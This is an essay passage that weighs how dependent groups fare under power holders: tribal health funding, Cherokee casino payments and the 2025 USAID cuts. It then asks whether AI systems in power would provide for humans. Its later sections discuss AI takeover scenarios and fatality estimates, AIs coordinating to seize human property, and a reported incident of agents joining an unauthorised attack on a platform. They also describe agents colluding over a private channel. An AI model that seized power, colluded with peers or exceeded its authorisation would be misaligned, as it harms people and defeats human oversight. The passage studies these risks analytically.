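The Indian Health Service (IHS) is poorly funded because the government's duty to provide care doesn't determine the budget. *Empirical Evidence and Conceptual Framework to Address the Indian Health Service Underfunding*, by Zhao, Jaggad and colleagues, explains that care for Native Americans is an obligation in principle, but Congress decides each year how much to spend on it. Bills in the early 2000s would have made this care an entitlement, with funding tied to need, but none passed. Automatic budget cuts in 2013 reduced the IHS budget by about 5%, whereas Congress had exempted Medicaid and veterans' health care.

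More recently, Congress has been kinder, and the IHS largely escaped the deep federal cuts of 2025. Lawmakers gave it $8.05 billion for 2026, slightly less than the year before, and approved another $5.31 billion in advance for 2027, according to Native News Online. The advance money lets clinics stay open if Congress fails to pass a budget on time.

### What treaties and self-government secured

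The trust relationship has kept many people alive despite its failures. In the mid-1950s, when the Indian Health Service was founded, about 63 of every 1,000 Native American babies died before their first birthday. The rate has since fallen by around 85%, and the gap with other Americans has narrowed. Much of the early improvement came from government-funded clean water, sanitation and treatment for infections.

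From 1953 Congress also tried to end the relationship through a policy called termination, under which it stopped recognising more than a hundred tribes and withdrew their federal services. The Menominee of Wisconsin owned a forest and a sawmill and seemed well able to manage alone. After their termination took effect in 1961, their hospital closed, they had to sell land to pay taxes, and their reservation became the poorest county in the state. Federal guardianship had served them badly, but losing it with nothing in return left them worse off. They campaigned to get their status back, and Congress restored it in 1973.

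Old treaties have sometimes proved very valuable to tribes. In the 1850s tribes in what is now Washington state gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish in their usual places. The state later arrested tribal members for fishing there. The federal government sued the state on the tribes' behalf, and in 1974 a judge ruled that the treaties entitled the tribes to up to half of the salmon and other fish that could be caught. The Supreme Court largely upheld this in 1979. By then the tribes had no way to threaten the state, but the treaties contained a specific promise and the federal government was willing to enforce it.

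Since 1975 tribes have also been able to take over federal programmes and run them with the money the government would have spent. They now manage about 60% of the IHS budget and run most of its clinics. Two tribal health systems, those of the Chickasaw Nation in Oklahoma and the Southcentral Foundation in Alaska, have won the presidential award for well-run organisations.

Tribes often manage their own affairs better than the federal government did. In a 1994 study of 75 forest-owning tribes, Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves found that when a tribe's own staff did more of the work and federal officials did less, each worker produced more timber and the timber sold for a better price. One likely reason is that the officials got the same salary whether or not the tribe made money. Incomes on reservations, even those without casinos, also grew faster in the 1990s than in the country as a whole,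 although they started from a very low level. The best-organised tribes were probably the first to take control, so self-government may not explain all of these gains.

Self-government also strengthened tribes' legal position. A tribe that takes over a clinic signs a contract with the government that covers overheads such as accounting and insurance. When the government underpaid those costs, tribes sued, and the Supreme Court repeatedly ruled that the government had to pay. Congress can still decide how much to spend on care, but one part of the government's vague duty to tribes is now a debt they can enforce in court.

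### The Eastern Cherokee casino payments

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, descend mainly from Cherokee who avoided the forced march west. In the mid-1990s the tribe decided to open a casino and share half of the profits equally among its members. In the early years, each adult received an average of about $4,000 a year, with no conditions. By coincidence, researchers led by Jane Costello of Duke University had been studying the mental health of 1,420 local children, about 350 of them Native American, since 1993. They could therefore compare the same children before and after the payments began.

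The payments lifted about one in seven of the Native American families out of poverty. Before the casino opened, children in those families had an average of 4.28 psychiatric symptoms, compared with 2.75 among children who had never been poor. Costello and her colleagues reported in 2003 that the number then fell to about the level of the never-poor children, while children whose families stayed poor did not improve. Behaviour problems such as aggression became less common, but anxiety and depression did not. Most of the improvement seemed to come from parents having more time to supervise their children once they were no longer poor.

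In 2010 Randall Akee, Costello and others looked at how the children turned out. The children were 9 to 13 when the study began, so the youngest lived at home for more years while their parents received the money. The researchers compared the younger and older children, and used their non-Native neighbours to account for other local changes. Among the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also made children 22% less likely to have committed a minor crime at 16 or 17. Their parents did not work noticeably less.

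Only about 50 of the children came from families that left poverty. The schooling result also has another possible explanation. The tribe puts children's shares in a fund, which they can collect at 18 if they have finished high school but otherwise only at 21, and that rule alone might persuade a teenager to stay in school. The improvement in behaviour is harder to explain this way, because many of those children were too young to be thinking about the payout.

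The Eastern Cherokee payments are good evidence that people can do well on money they did not work for. The Osage had also received equal shares of the income from property they owned together, and their shares were much larger. But adult Eastern Cherokee received their money without a guardian, from a council they elected. Only children had to wait for theirs, and the wait applied to every child and ended on a known date.

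The Eastern Cherokee are not completely secure in Pettit's sense, because tribal casinos operate under a 1988 law that Congress could repeal. But the tribe's casino employs thousands of people, many of whom are not Cherokee, and North Carolina receives part of the revenue from its table games. If Congress tried to close the casino, the tribe would have the support of many voters with their own reasons to keep it open.

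## Foreign aid recipients after the 2025 cuts

The Eastern Cherokee have neighbours with votes who would help defend their casino, but a farmer in Malawi whose HIV medicine comes from the United States has no vote there, pays no American taxes and produces little that Americans would miss. Foreign aid is therefore about as close as governments come to supporting people out of pure goodwill, although they have always had other motives for giving it.

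### How much rich countries give, and why

Official development assistance is the money that governments give, or lend on easy terms, to help poorer countries develop. In 1970 the United Nations set a target of 0.7% of national income, which most donors have never met. The OECD (2026) puts this aid at 0.34% of donors' national income in 2024 and 0.26%, or $174.3 billion, in 2025. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded the target in 2025.

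These shares can be used to test the argument that a tiny part of AI wealth would be enough. If everyone with an income in the AI economy gave away 0.34% of it, world output would have to grow about 400-fold for the gifts to reach $20,000 for every person alive.

Much of the aid also serves the donors' own interests. The United States founded its aid agency, USAID, in 1961, partly to win allies against the Soviet Union. According to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), aid had fallen for three years in a row only once before, from 1992 to 1995, just after the Cold War. In 2025 Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including money from European Union institutions. That was more than donor governments gave directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa.

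In a 2006 paper, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker measured how much leverage is worth to an aid recipient. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries for two-year terms. The two found that a country's American aid rose by 59% when it took a seat and fell back when it left. The increase was larger in years when the council's votes mattered more. The country's poverty had not changed, so the extra money was payment for its vote. But most of the aid predated the country's term and continued after it, and some of that was probably goodwill.

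### The end of USAID

By 2024 USAID managed more than $35 billion a year. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump suspended foreign aid, with exceptions for emergency food and some military aid. Clinics and warehouses received orders to stop work within days. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, soon issued a waiver for life-saving programmes, but many of them couldn't get paid because the agency had lost most of its staff and its payment system was barely working.

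On 10 March Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. The agency closed on 1 July, less than six months after the suspension, and the State Department took over what remained. The administration said that USAID had wasted billions and achieved little since the Cold War.

Elon Musk led the cost-cutting team that dismantled USAID, and boasted in February 2025 of feeding it "into the wood chipper". He denies that the cuts killed people. He also predicts a universal high income, though he may well feel differently about Americans than about foreigners. Still, this is one of the few cases in which an owner of an AI company has had a say in whether people without leverage kept receiving support.

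After inflation, American aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, a drop of about $38 billion, to $29.0 billion. Germany became the largest donor for the first time, even though it also cut its aid. Britain had announced in February that it would reduce aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) describes major donors in general making the same choice.

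Total aid fell by 23.1%, the largest drop on record, and the OECD expects it to fall another 6.9% in 2026. Aid given directly to sub-Saharan Africa would then be at its lowest since the early 2000s.

Tight budgets explain only part of the cuts. Aid grew by 38% across the two oil shocks of the 1970s, and it rose through the financial crisis of 2008. In the United States, at least, the cuts came mainly from a change in the government's priorities. The cuts to health aid that the administration proposed for 2026 were worth about 0.2% of federal spending, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

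### The estimate of 14 million deaths

The day before USAID closed, the medical journal *The Lancet* published the best-known estimate of the cuts' effects. The researchers calculated that the agency had prevented 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, and that defunding it could cause about 14 million more deaths by 2030.

One study sorted 133 countries into four bands by how much USAID spent per inhabitant each year, from less than $2 to more than $7. Death rates were 15% lower in the top band than in the bottom one, after adjusting for factors such as income, piped water and hospital beds, and for differences between countries that don't change over time. The study estimated the number of deaths prevented by setting aid to zero in its model and calculating how many more people would have died.

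The forecast compares aid at its 2023 level with an 83% cut in 2025 and no USAID money from 2026. Its range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million deaths accounts for statistical uncertainty, but not for the possibility that the model overstates the effect of aid.

The statistician Aaron Brown argued that the claim that USAID saved 90 million lives is wildly overstated. In Reason's *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?*, he calculated that 79 million more people would have died over the period if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, so USAID would have to be responsible for the whole improvement and more. But the world's population was also getting older, so the death rate would have risen if health care had stood still. Brown accepted this point a year later, in Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026). Adjusting for age raises the 79 million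 to 160 million, and USAID would have had to prevent 58% of those deaths. That is still very hard to believe of one agency, but not impossible.

Brown also claims, unfairly, that the researchers merely matched two trends and that rising share prices would have fitted as well. The researchers compared countries that received different amounts of aid. They also checked deaths from injuries, which this kind of aid should hardly affect, and found no significant link with aid.

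A better objection is that countries that get a lot of money from USAID also get a lot from other donors, so the estimate for USAID may include the effects of other donors' aid. The same research group later studied aid from all donors and found that it lowered death rates by 23%. USAID provided roughly a sixth of that aid, yet the earlier paper had linked it to a 15% reduction. *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, an amateur replication without the full set of adjustments, found a much weaker relationship than the published one.

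A simpler problem with the forecast is that USAID's money did not all disappear. By early 2026 the researchers put the loss at nearly 40%, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. If deaths rise in proportion to the cut, a 40% loss every year would lower the forecast from 14 million deaths to about 6 million. The group's newer study forecasts 9.4 million deaths by 2030 from all donors' cuts combined, or 22.6 million if the cuts get much deeper.

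The Center for Global Development (2025) used a more transparent method, dividing the dollars cut by the estimated cost of saving a life, which was $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid. American health spending was $3.1 billion lower in the 2025 fiscal year than the year before, which implies about 900,000 deaths. Humanitarian spending was $1.9 billion lower, which implies about 109,000 more. Using 2023 as the baseline instead gives a total of about 510,000 deaths.

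This estimate is more believable than the *Lancet* figure, but it assumes that officials cut good and bad programmes alike and that nobody else replaced the lost aid. The think tank says all such estimates are guesswork until there are field data.

### What has happened to HIV patients

The data that exist are mostly about HIV. They show better outcomes than many people feared, at least for patients already on treatment.

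The number of people taking HIV drugs worldwide rose from 31.1 million in 2024 to 32.1 million in 2025, according to *Global HIV statistics* (2026) by UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme. UNAIDS estimates that AIDS-related deaths fell from 600,000 to 570,000, but its range for 2025 is 430,000 to 780,000, so the fall could easily be an error. Still, a disaster as large as the gloomiest forecasts would probably have shown up in the treatment numbers.

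The main American HIV programme is PEPFAR, which President George W. Bush started in 2003. The State Department published no results from it for more than a year after the freeze. In April 2026 the department released figures for July to September 2025. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) compares them with figures for the same months of 2024.

| July to September | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
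|---|---|---|---|
| People on HIV treatment | 20.4 million | 20.3 million | about 0% |
| People starting treatment | 463,500 | 389,100 | −16% |
| People tested for HIV | 23.7 million | 19.6 million | −17% |
| People starting preventive drugs | 659,400 | 388,000 | −41% |
| Orphans, other vulnerable children and relatives helped | 6.5 million | 1.7 million | −74% |

The last row may exaggerate the decline, because clinics no longer had to report that number.

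Michigan Public (2026) reported that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, called the results "very, very good". That is a fair description of the treatment results, given that spending on the programme had fallen by roughly 30% (ABC News (2026)). One reason, Brian Honermann of the AIDS charity amfAR told The Spokesman-Review, is that health ministries own and run more than 75% of the treatment sites, so the clinics could stay open without American money. Results for the earlier months were probably worse, but the State Department did not publish them, blaming the disruption.

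The fall in testing could mean that fewer people are catching HIV or that fewer infected people know they have it. Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development fears the second, and is quoted in The Herald's *US figures suggest HIV aid was maintained* (2026) as saying "we're building up problems for the future". By November, Euronews' *Aid cuts leave 446,000 fewer people on HIV prevention drugs, UN warns* (2026) reported a large fall in the number of people taking these drugs.

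The losses were worst for people whose own governments dislike them. Foreign donors had paid for 80% of HIV prevention in sub-Saharan Africa. UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) cites a study of 47 countries in which community-led services shrank by 85% for gay men and by 82% for sex workers. A government might take over paying for its voters' treatment, but it is much less likely to fund clinics for groups its laws criminalize.

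A new injection, lenacapavir, protects people from HIV for six months at a time, and generic versions should cost $40 a year in eligible poorer countries from 2027, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). UNAIDS estimates that 20 million people need preventive drugs. Supplying them all at that price would cost $800 million a year, less than 0.5% of what donors still spend on aid. By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received the injection.

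### Malaria, children and food

The effects on other diseases are much harder to determine. The Center for Global Development cites reports of a sharp rise in malaria deaths in northern Cameroon, where drugs ran short, and of more deaths from malnutrition in northern Nigeria, Somalia and the Rohingya refugee camps near Myanmar. The situation may get worse, since the OECD expects aid for malaria control to fall by as much as 59.6% between 2024 and 2026.

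The Gates Foundation estimated that 4.8 million children under five died in 2025, up from 4.6 million in 2024, which would be the first increase this century. But that figure comes from a model. Many of the poorest countries don't register most deaths, and the cuts ended some of the programmes that collected health data. Brown points out that fewer people died in Egypt in May 2025 than in May 2024, but Egypt is not among the poorest countries, and one month is very little evidence.

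Food rations are easier to track because the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN agency that distributes them, announces their size. Kakuma, a camp in Kenya's dry north-west, and the settlement beside it hold about 300,000 people, mostly from South Sudan and Somalia. Kenya makes it difficult for refugees to work or live outside the camps, so they have almost nothing they could withhold to gain leverage. The United States had been the main funder of their food.

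A full ration is about 2,100 kilocalories a day. The World Food Programme was already short of money before 2025, and by March of that year people in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp were getting around 40% of a full ration. In June the agency cut this to 28%, or fewer than 600 kilocalories, and stopped the small cash payments people had used to buy vegetables and milk. More than 13% of young children and of pregnant and breastfeeding women in Kenya's camps were acutely malnourished, above the level aid agencies treat as an emergency.

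In August the WFP began allocating food by need, giving the neediest families 40% of a full ration, the next group 20% and the rest nothing. Refugees had protested in March and again in late July, but the police broke up the protests and the rations did not improve. At the end of September the United States agreed to give the WFP $66 million for refugees in Kenya, about 40% less than the year before.

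The WFP did not want any of this. It was benevolent, was there with the refugees and knew exactly how hungry people were, but the refugees ultimately depended on a government 12,000 kilometres away.

### Who rescued what

Congress did the most to protect HIV funding. In June 2025 the administration asked it to cancel about $9 billion in approved spending, including $400 million for PEPFAR. Several Republican senators objected to the HIV cut, and the White House dropped it to get the rest passed. By the end of the year, Congress and the administration had cancelled perhaps $10 billion of foreign aid, but only $500 million of that came from the $10 billion global health budget. Humanitarian aid fell from $8.7 billion to $5.9 billion. For 2026 Congress approved around $9.4 billion for global health, well over twice what the administration had requested.

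PEPFAR had unusually influential allies. A Republican president founded it, supporters credit it with saving 26 million lives, and evangelical and Catholic organisations run some of its clinics and know how to talk to Republican politicians. Like the parents who sued over Willowbrook, these organisations were third-party enforcers with leverage of their own, whereas refugees in Kenya had no comparable advocates in Washington.

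Even Congress, which approves the money, could not make the administration spend it. Between late January and the end of September 2025, the government issued only one new disaster-relief award of more than $2 million, according to the Center for Global Development. It went to the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which Israel and the United States backed.

Aid organisations went to court and won part of what they asked for. In March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to block an order that made the government pay nearly $2 billion for completed work. But in September it allowed the administration to withhold $4 billion that Congress had approved for future aid. The government had to pay its debts to contractors, but patients and refugees had no contract to enforce. The epidemiologist Chris Beyrer has asked whether they had a human right to more warning, in a comment excerpted in HIFA's *Legitimate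 expectations and the abrupt cessation of US aid* (2026). A patient in Malawi would have no obvious court in which to claim that right.

Some recipients' governments also committed more money. Nigeria's legislature quickly approved an extra $200 million for health, against an estimated $500 million fall in American health aid, and South Africa promised more money for HIV treatment. Across poorer countries, domestic spending on HIV rose by 4% in 2025, or about $400 million. That replaced roughly a quarter of the $1.5 billion that foreign donors had withdrawn.

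Philanthropy replaced little of the lost aid. Project Resource Optimization, a group of former USAID staff, listed the most cost-effective cancelled programmes and helped find about $110 million for them. That money probably did a great deal of good, but it was 0.3% of the $38 billion fall in American aid. The Gates Foundation spends about $9 billion a year, most of which was already going to similar causes. Fatema Sumar of Harvard's Center for International Development said in GBH's *A year after USAID cuts local groups say impact on humanitarian work* (2026) that other governments were not making up part of the difference, though some people had expected them to.

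Private donors had enough money to replace the lost American aid for a time. Anthropic's new fund alone is worth enough to have covered the cut for about two years.

### Whether sixty years is a long time

Ending USAID seems to have done its opponents little political harm. The people who lost most could not vote against them, and most voters had only a vague idea of what the agency did. In polls, the average American guesses that foreign aid takes up about a quarter of the federal budget, when it took up about 1%. Pensioners, by contrast, notice a cut to their pensions at once and can vote against the politicians responsible.

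Those who think goodwill can protect aid recipients can fairly point out that USAID lasted 64 years, under presidents of both parties, and that many promises between people with plenty of leverage don't last as long. The United States still gave $29 billion in 2025, more than 40% of what it gave the year before. Eight of the 34 main donors kept their aid steady or increased it. Norway gives 1.03% of its national income in aid, even though it needs very little from countries like Malawi.

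The record is less comforting for someone who would have to depend on aid for life. One collapse in 64 years suggests a risk of very roughly 1.6% a year, which would give a person about a 28% chance of getting through 80 years without one. We can't know the true risk from a single event. The United States also had a selfish reason to give aid during the Cold War, which lasted for much of those 64 years, so the period of mostly disinterested aid is closer to half as long.

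The remaining aid may also depend more on what recipients can offer in return. The United States is replacing the old programmes with health agreements negotiated separately with each government. According to HIV i-Base's *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*, these agreements include long-term commitments to hand over health records and other data, and preferential contracts for American companies. Aid may become more secure for countries that can offer such terms, but people whose data and markets were worth nothing to the donor could not offer them.

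Averages over decades also don't show how even a short interruption in aid can harm people who depend on it. HIV patients have to take their drugs every day for life, because the virus usually returns within weeks of stopping. In Kakuma, the American money that arrived at the end of September could buy food for October, but it came too late to feed a two-year-old over the summer.

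## Whether AI systems in power would provide for humans

All power holders so far have been human, and even the worst of them needed other people to carry out their orders. AI systems that controlled the farms, power stations and weapons would not need anyone. They would not grow old or have parents who rely on pensions, so they would lack most of the selfish reasons taxpayers have for supporting people who don't work.

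If such systems held power, they might run the economy but respect the land, shares and savings that people already owned, and people would live on the returns. Humans might instead be wards of benevolent AIs, with no human court that could overrule their guardians. Or the AIs might be indifferent to humans, as a developer is to the beetles in a field he builds on.

Humans who live as owners would need AIs to follow rules, whether or not the AIs care about anyone, while humans who live as the AIs' wards would need the AIs to care about them. If the AIs ignored humans, people could only hope that the AIs never found a better use for the resources they live on.

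### Earth's share of the sunlight

People who want AI to advance as fast as possible often say that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth certainly looks cheap. It is a disc of radius *r* = 6,371 km at a distance *d* = 149.6 million km from the Sun, and by that distance the sunlight has spread over a whole sphere. Earth's share is therefore

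π*r*² / 4π*d*² = ¼ × (6,371 / 149,600,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for Earth and give up less than a billionth of their energy.

In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, responded to the argument that AIs collecting the Sun's energy would leave a gap for the tiny share that reaches Earth. He compared that share to $77 of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods group LVMH. Arnault will not give $77 to a stranger who asks for it. He could easily afford to, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it. Yudkowsky argued that AIs would likewise lose some energy by leaving the gap, and would close it if they were indifferent to humans.

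Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that humans could pay for their sunlight by working. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but the law assumes that both continue to exist. In a made-up example, an acre keeps one family alive, and the family makes goods worth $10,000 a year to the AIs. If the AIs could earn $50,000 a year by covering the acre with solar panels, they would gain more from taking the acre than from trading with the family.

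The argument holds for an indifferent power holder, but Arnault isn't indifferent to everyone. He has given roughly $100 million to charity, or about 0.06% of his fortune. That share is more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. The stranger is also one of eight billion people, and giving each of them $77 would cost over $600 billion, which is more than Arnault has, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare sunlight for.

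Yudkowsky's defenders answer that Arnault picks his own causes, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. Humanity would likewise compete for an AI's generosity with other species, older AI models and any new beings the AI might like to create. Both sides can agree that needing few resources helps humans only if the AIs want them to live, so the dispute is about whether they would.

### Whether AIs would care even slightly

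Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems in power might well provide for humans. Humans are the only highly intelligent species available to study, and they spend far more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures, such as through nature reserves. Humans came to do this without being designed to, whereas AI companies train their models on human writing and reward them for treating people well. Christiano therefore finds it strange to be confident that AIs would care a million times less than humans do. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

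Yudkowsky argues that human kindness came from several accidents. Our ancestors lived among relatives, had to trade favours, and understood others by imagining themselves in their place. AI training reproduces none of these conditions. Christiano responds that if so many different accidents each produced a little kindness, kindness can't be very hard to produce, and that AI training will have accidents of its own. This seems a fair objection to near-certainty that AIs would be indifferent, though a single example of an intelligent species can't support much confidence either way.

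In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers whether AIs that seize power against their developers' intentions and then industrialise very fast would keep people alive. He estimates that doing so would probably delay them by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. He thinks it 85% likely that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and 20% likely that a slight motive would not be enough. That gives a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that AIs would have a slight motive and that it would be enough.

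AIs with only a slight motive to provide for humans might still not do it. Very impatient AIs might mind even a month's delay to their other plans. Rival AIs might be racing each other, so that any that stopped to look after people would fall behind. Or the AIs might never get round to it, just as people rarely get round to things they care about only a trillionth as much as their main business.

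Many people could also die during the takeover itself, if killing them made the takeover easier. Greenblatt guesses that such a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks relatively few deaths or extinction are both more likely than an outcome in between, because people would fight back before factories crowded them out.

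Greenblatt acknowledges that these numbers are guesses. One reader who followed the same steps estimated at most a 15% chance that AIs would care at all.

Survival is also a much lower standard than a decent life. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared very slightly about people might keep them alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans. It might preserve them only as digital copies of their brains, which could take about a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve Earth. An AI that wanted to save humanity with as few resources as possible would have no reason to provide more than survival.

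AIs without any affection for humans might still spare them for the sake of a bargain with someone else. An AI might expect to meet alien civilisations, or other AIs as strong as itself, and they could be wary of a partner that had killed its own makers. Sparing humans would use few of the AI's resources and would show that it could be trusted. Greenblatt also considers whether outsiders who cared about humans would compensate an AI for keeping them alive. Such outsiders would be very remote third-party enforcers. They would have to exist, find out what had happened and care about humans in particular, and humans could not appeal to them for better food in the meantime.

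### What slight care would buy

Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks that even an AI with some concern for weaker creatures would probably not give humans what they want. It might grant people's wishes literally and let them wreck their lives, or it might try to improve the people themselves. Soares suspects that humans who met a young alien species would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted, and an AI could have equally firm ideas about what humans should become.

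Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes noticing when someone hates your help and trying something else. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that AIs would keep humans alive but warp them, rather than kill them.

Christiano's argument is stronger for food, housing and medicine, because nearly everyone wants these things and an AI capable of taking over the world would almost certainly know that. But the AI might still not care enough to cover the cost. Suppose it would pay at most $1 to keep a person alive. That may be enough while air, sunlight and soil are free. If industry uses them up, somebody has to manufacture a place for people to live, and if that costs $2 a person, people die just as they would have if the AI had not cared at all.

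An AI could have other slight preferences. If it slightly wanted humans to live but wanted a little more strongly to turn Earth into something else, it would not spare Earth, even though doing so would take few resources.

### Whether AIs would respect human property

Property may protect people even if no one cares about them. Most people leave a billionaire's fortune alone because they want their own savings to be safe, not out of kindness. Some economically minded writers expect AIs to reason similarly. They expect there to be many AIs, some much cleverer than others, which would need laws and contracts to deal with one another. If the AIs agreed to rob humans, each would have to consider that it might be robbed next.

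A small calculation shows when this would work. Let humans own a share *h* of all wealth. If the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what they have, each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). But let the seizure also create a chance *q* that the AI later loses everything in the same way. Its expected wealth rises only if

(1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) > 1, that is, if *q* < *h*.

If humans owned 20% of everything, AIs would gain by seizing it unless doing so added at least a 20% risk of losing everything. If humans owned only 0.1%, a 0.1% risk would deter the AIs. So people might be safer as their share of the economy shrank, as long as the economy grew enough for that share to support them.

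But the AIs could bring *q* close to zero by agreeing on a rule that applied only to humans. Power holders have done this before. The United States broke up Native American reservations and opened much of the land to settlers, who did not conclude that their own farms were at risk. Humans would be even easier to single out than Native Americans were.

Optimists reply that coordination is hard and would get harder with billions of AIs. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators attributed this partly to a general inclination to help their peers. In another case, groups of Claude agents colluded almost as soon as they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when their goals conflicted. This early evidence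 suggests that AIs can coordinate against outside rules when they want the same thing, but it is harder to say whether they would all want to stop providing for humans.

AIs could also end up with most human property without breaking any law. Even if everyone's property rights were respected, far cleverer AIs could talk people into bad deals. People could lose their shares this way, as many Russians lost their privatization vouchers in the 1990s. Rules against selling shares would help if the AIs followed them.

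### Competition for land and energy

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that life could be very pleasant for a long time after AI takes over the work. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he describes people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. He sees the danger coming when that economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. A family on an acre of land would then be using resources that could support perhaps millions of digital minds. The AIs, or a government that listened to them, might see the family as "criminally decadent".

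The sunlight on an acre may not be enough to power millions of minds. An acre receives about 800 kilowatts on average, counting nights and clouds. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so with no energy losses an acre could power 40,000 minds that efficient. It could power a million only if each used less than a watt. But the argument is almost as strong with 40,000 minds as with millions.

The argument is unusual because it implies that people would be at risk even if the AIs were kind. An AI that gave equal weight to every mind would have a strong reason to give the acre to the 40,000. Humans would need AIs that cared specifically about humans, or about creatures that already exist, and not just about welfare in general.

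Scarcity alone would make landowners richer, since the machines would have to rent or buy their land. Duvenaud offers the English aristocracy as a warning, because it owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and mostly missed out on the new wealth. But many landed families profited from coal and city rents for most of the nineteenth century, and a few still own large parts of central London. Their position weakened when cheap imported grain pushed down farm rents and governments taxed their estates.

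Taxes could also force humans off land they own. If an acre could earn a machine $10 million a year and the government taxed land on what it could earn, a family that only wanted to live there could not pay the tax. Many Native American families lost their allotments over unpaid taxes in much the same way. Tenants would be at risk sooner, once machines could outbid them.

Duvenaud admits he doesn't have a "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not go on receiving some small rent forever, and agrees that keeping them alive would be very cheap. AIs that spared Earth would grow more slowly than AIs that did not, the same handicap that generous human owners face. But if they were spreading through space and sparing Earth cost them a billionth of their wealth each year, they would be only 0.1% behind after a million years. If all the competitors were still confined to Earth, the handicap could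 be serious.

### What happened to horses

Humans have already made one large population of workers redundant, namely horses and mules. The United States had about 26 million of them in 1915, but cars, lorries and tractors took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

Farmers gave up horses because they were expensive to keep, not because anyone disliked them. At their peak, horses ate what grew on roughly a quarter of American cropland. Farmers who bought tractors could sell crops from that land instead, which is very close to the competition that Duvenaud describes.

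Many of the unwanted horses went to slaughter for glue, leather and fertiliser, and in the 1930s one dog-food maker in Illinois was reportedly killing some 50,000 a year. But killing probably explains less of the decline than people assume. The population fell from 26 million to 3 million over 45 years, which is just under 5% a year. Horses live for about 25 years, so their numbers would have fallen almost that fast if owners had stopped breeding them and let the ones they had die of old age.

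The United States now has more than 6 million horses, because people got richer and some of them like horses. Most are kept for riding, showing or racing, and fewer than one in ten does ordinary work. A pleasure horse usually lives much better than a streetcar horse did in 1890, when streetcar horses were often worn out after about five years.

Horses also have human advocates. In 1971 Congress protected wild horses on public land after a campaign in which thousands of schoolchildren wrote letters. The government now feeds tens of thousands of horses that the range cannot support. The last American horse slaughterhouses closed in 2007, though owners still send unwanted horses abroad for slaughter.

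If the same thing happened to humans, a smaller number might live very comfortably as wards because some AIs enjoyed having them around. This would not help the people left out, and it depends on AIs finding humans as appealing as humans find horses.

The comparison with horses is too gloomy in some respects. Horses never owned anything, and they could not object, vote or go to court. Humans start out owning everything, and they are designing the AIs, so they have a chance to build in care or respect for property before AIs hold power. But horse numbers could fall without much cruelty because owners controlled the breeding. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so AIs that wanted fewer humans would have to stop births or let people die.

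In another respect, the comparison with horses is too hopeful, because humans, unlike the horses that tractors replaced, could build a rival to the AIs in power. Even AIs otherwise indifferent to humans might therefore try to disarm or confine them.

### How current models share

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight language models, mostly small ones, as the dictator in the dictator game, with up to 100 answers per model in each setting. The study used ten wordings of the same request and varied the amount, the currency and the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model). Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28%. When Grok, Gemini and Llama departed from an equal split, they often gave away more than half, while Qwen was more selfish.

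Small changes in wording greatly affected how much some models gave. Gemini gave far more when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin", its synonym. Several models gave more under the system prompt DeepSeek wrote for its own chatbot. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more after the researchers induced sadness.

People can easily change a model's character. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model 100 units to divide. It gave away 46.4% on average, but only 22.1% if the prompt called it selfish. They then found patterns of activity inside the model that differed between its generous and selfish answers. They could move its gifts towards an equal split or towards nothing by strengthening or weakening these patterns, without changing the prompt. The same adjustment worked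 in other games. In one where the model invests money with a partner it has to trust, it invested an average of 16.4% normally, 43.2% with the generous setting and 2.8% with the selfish one.

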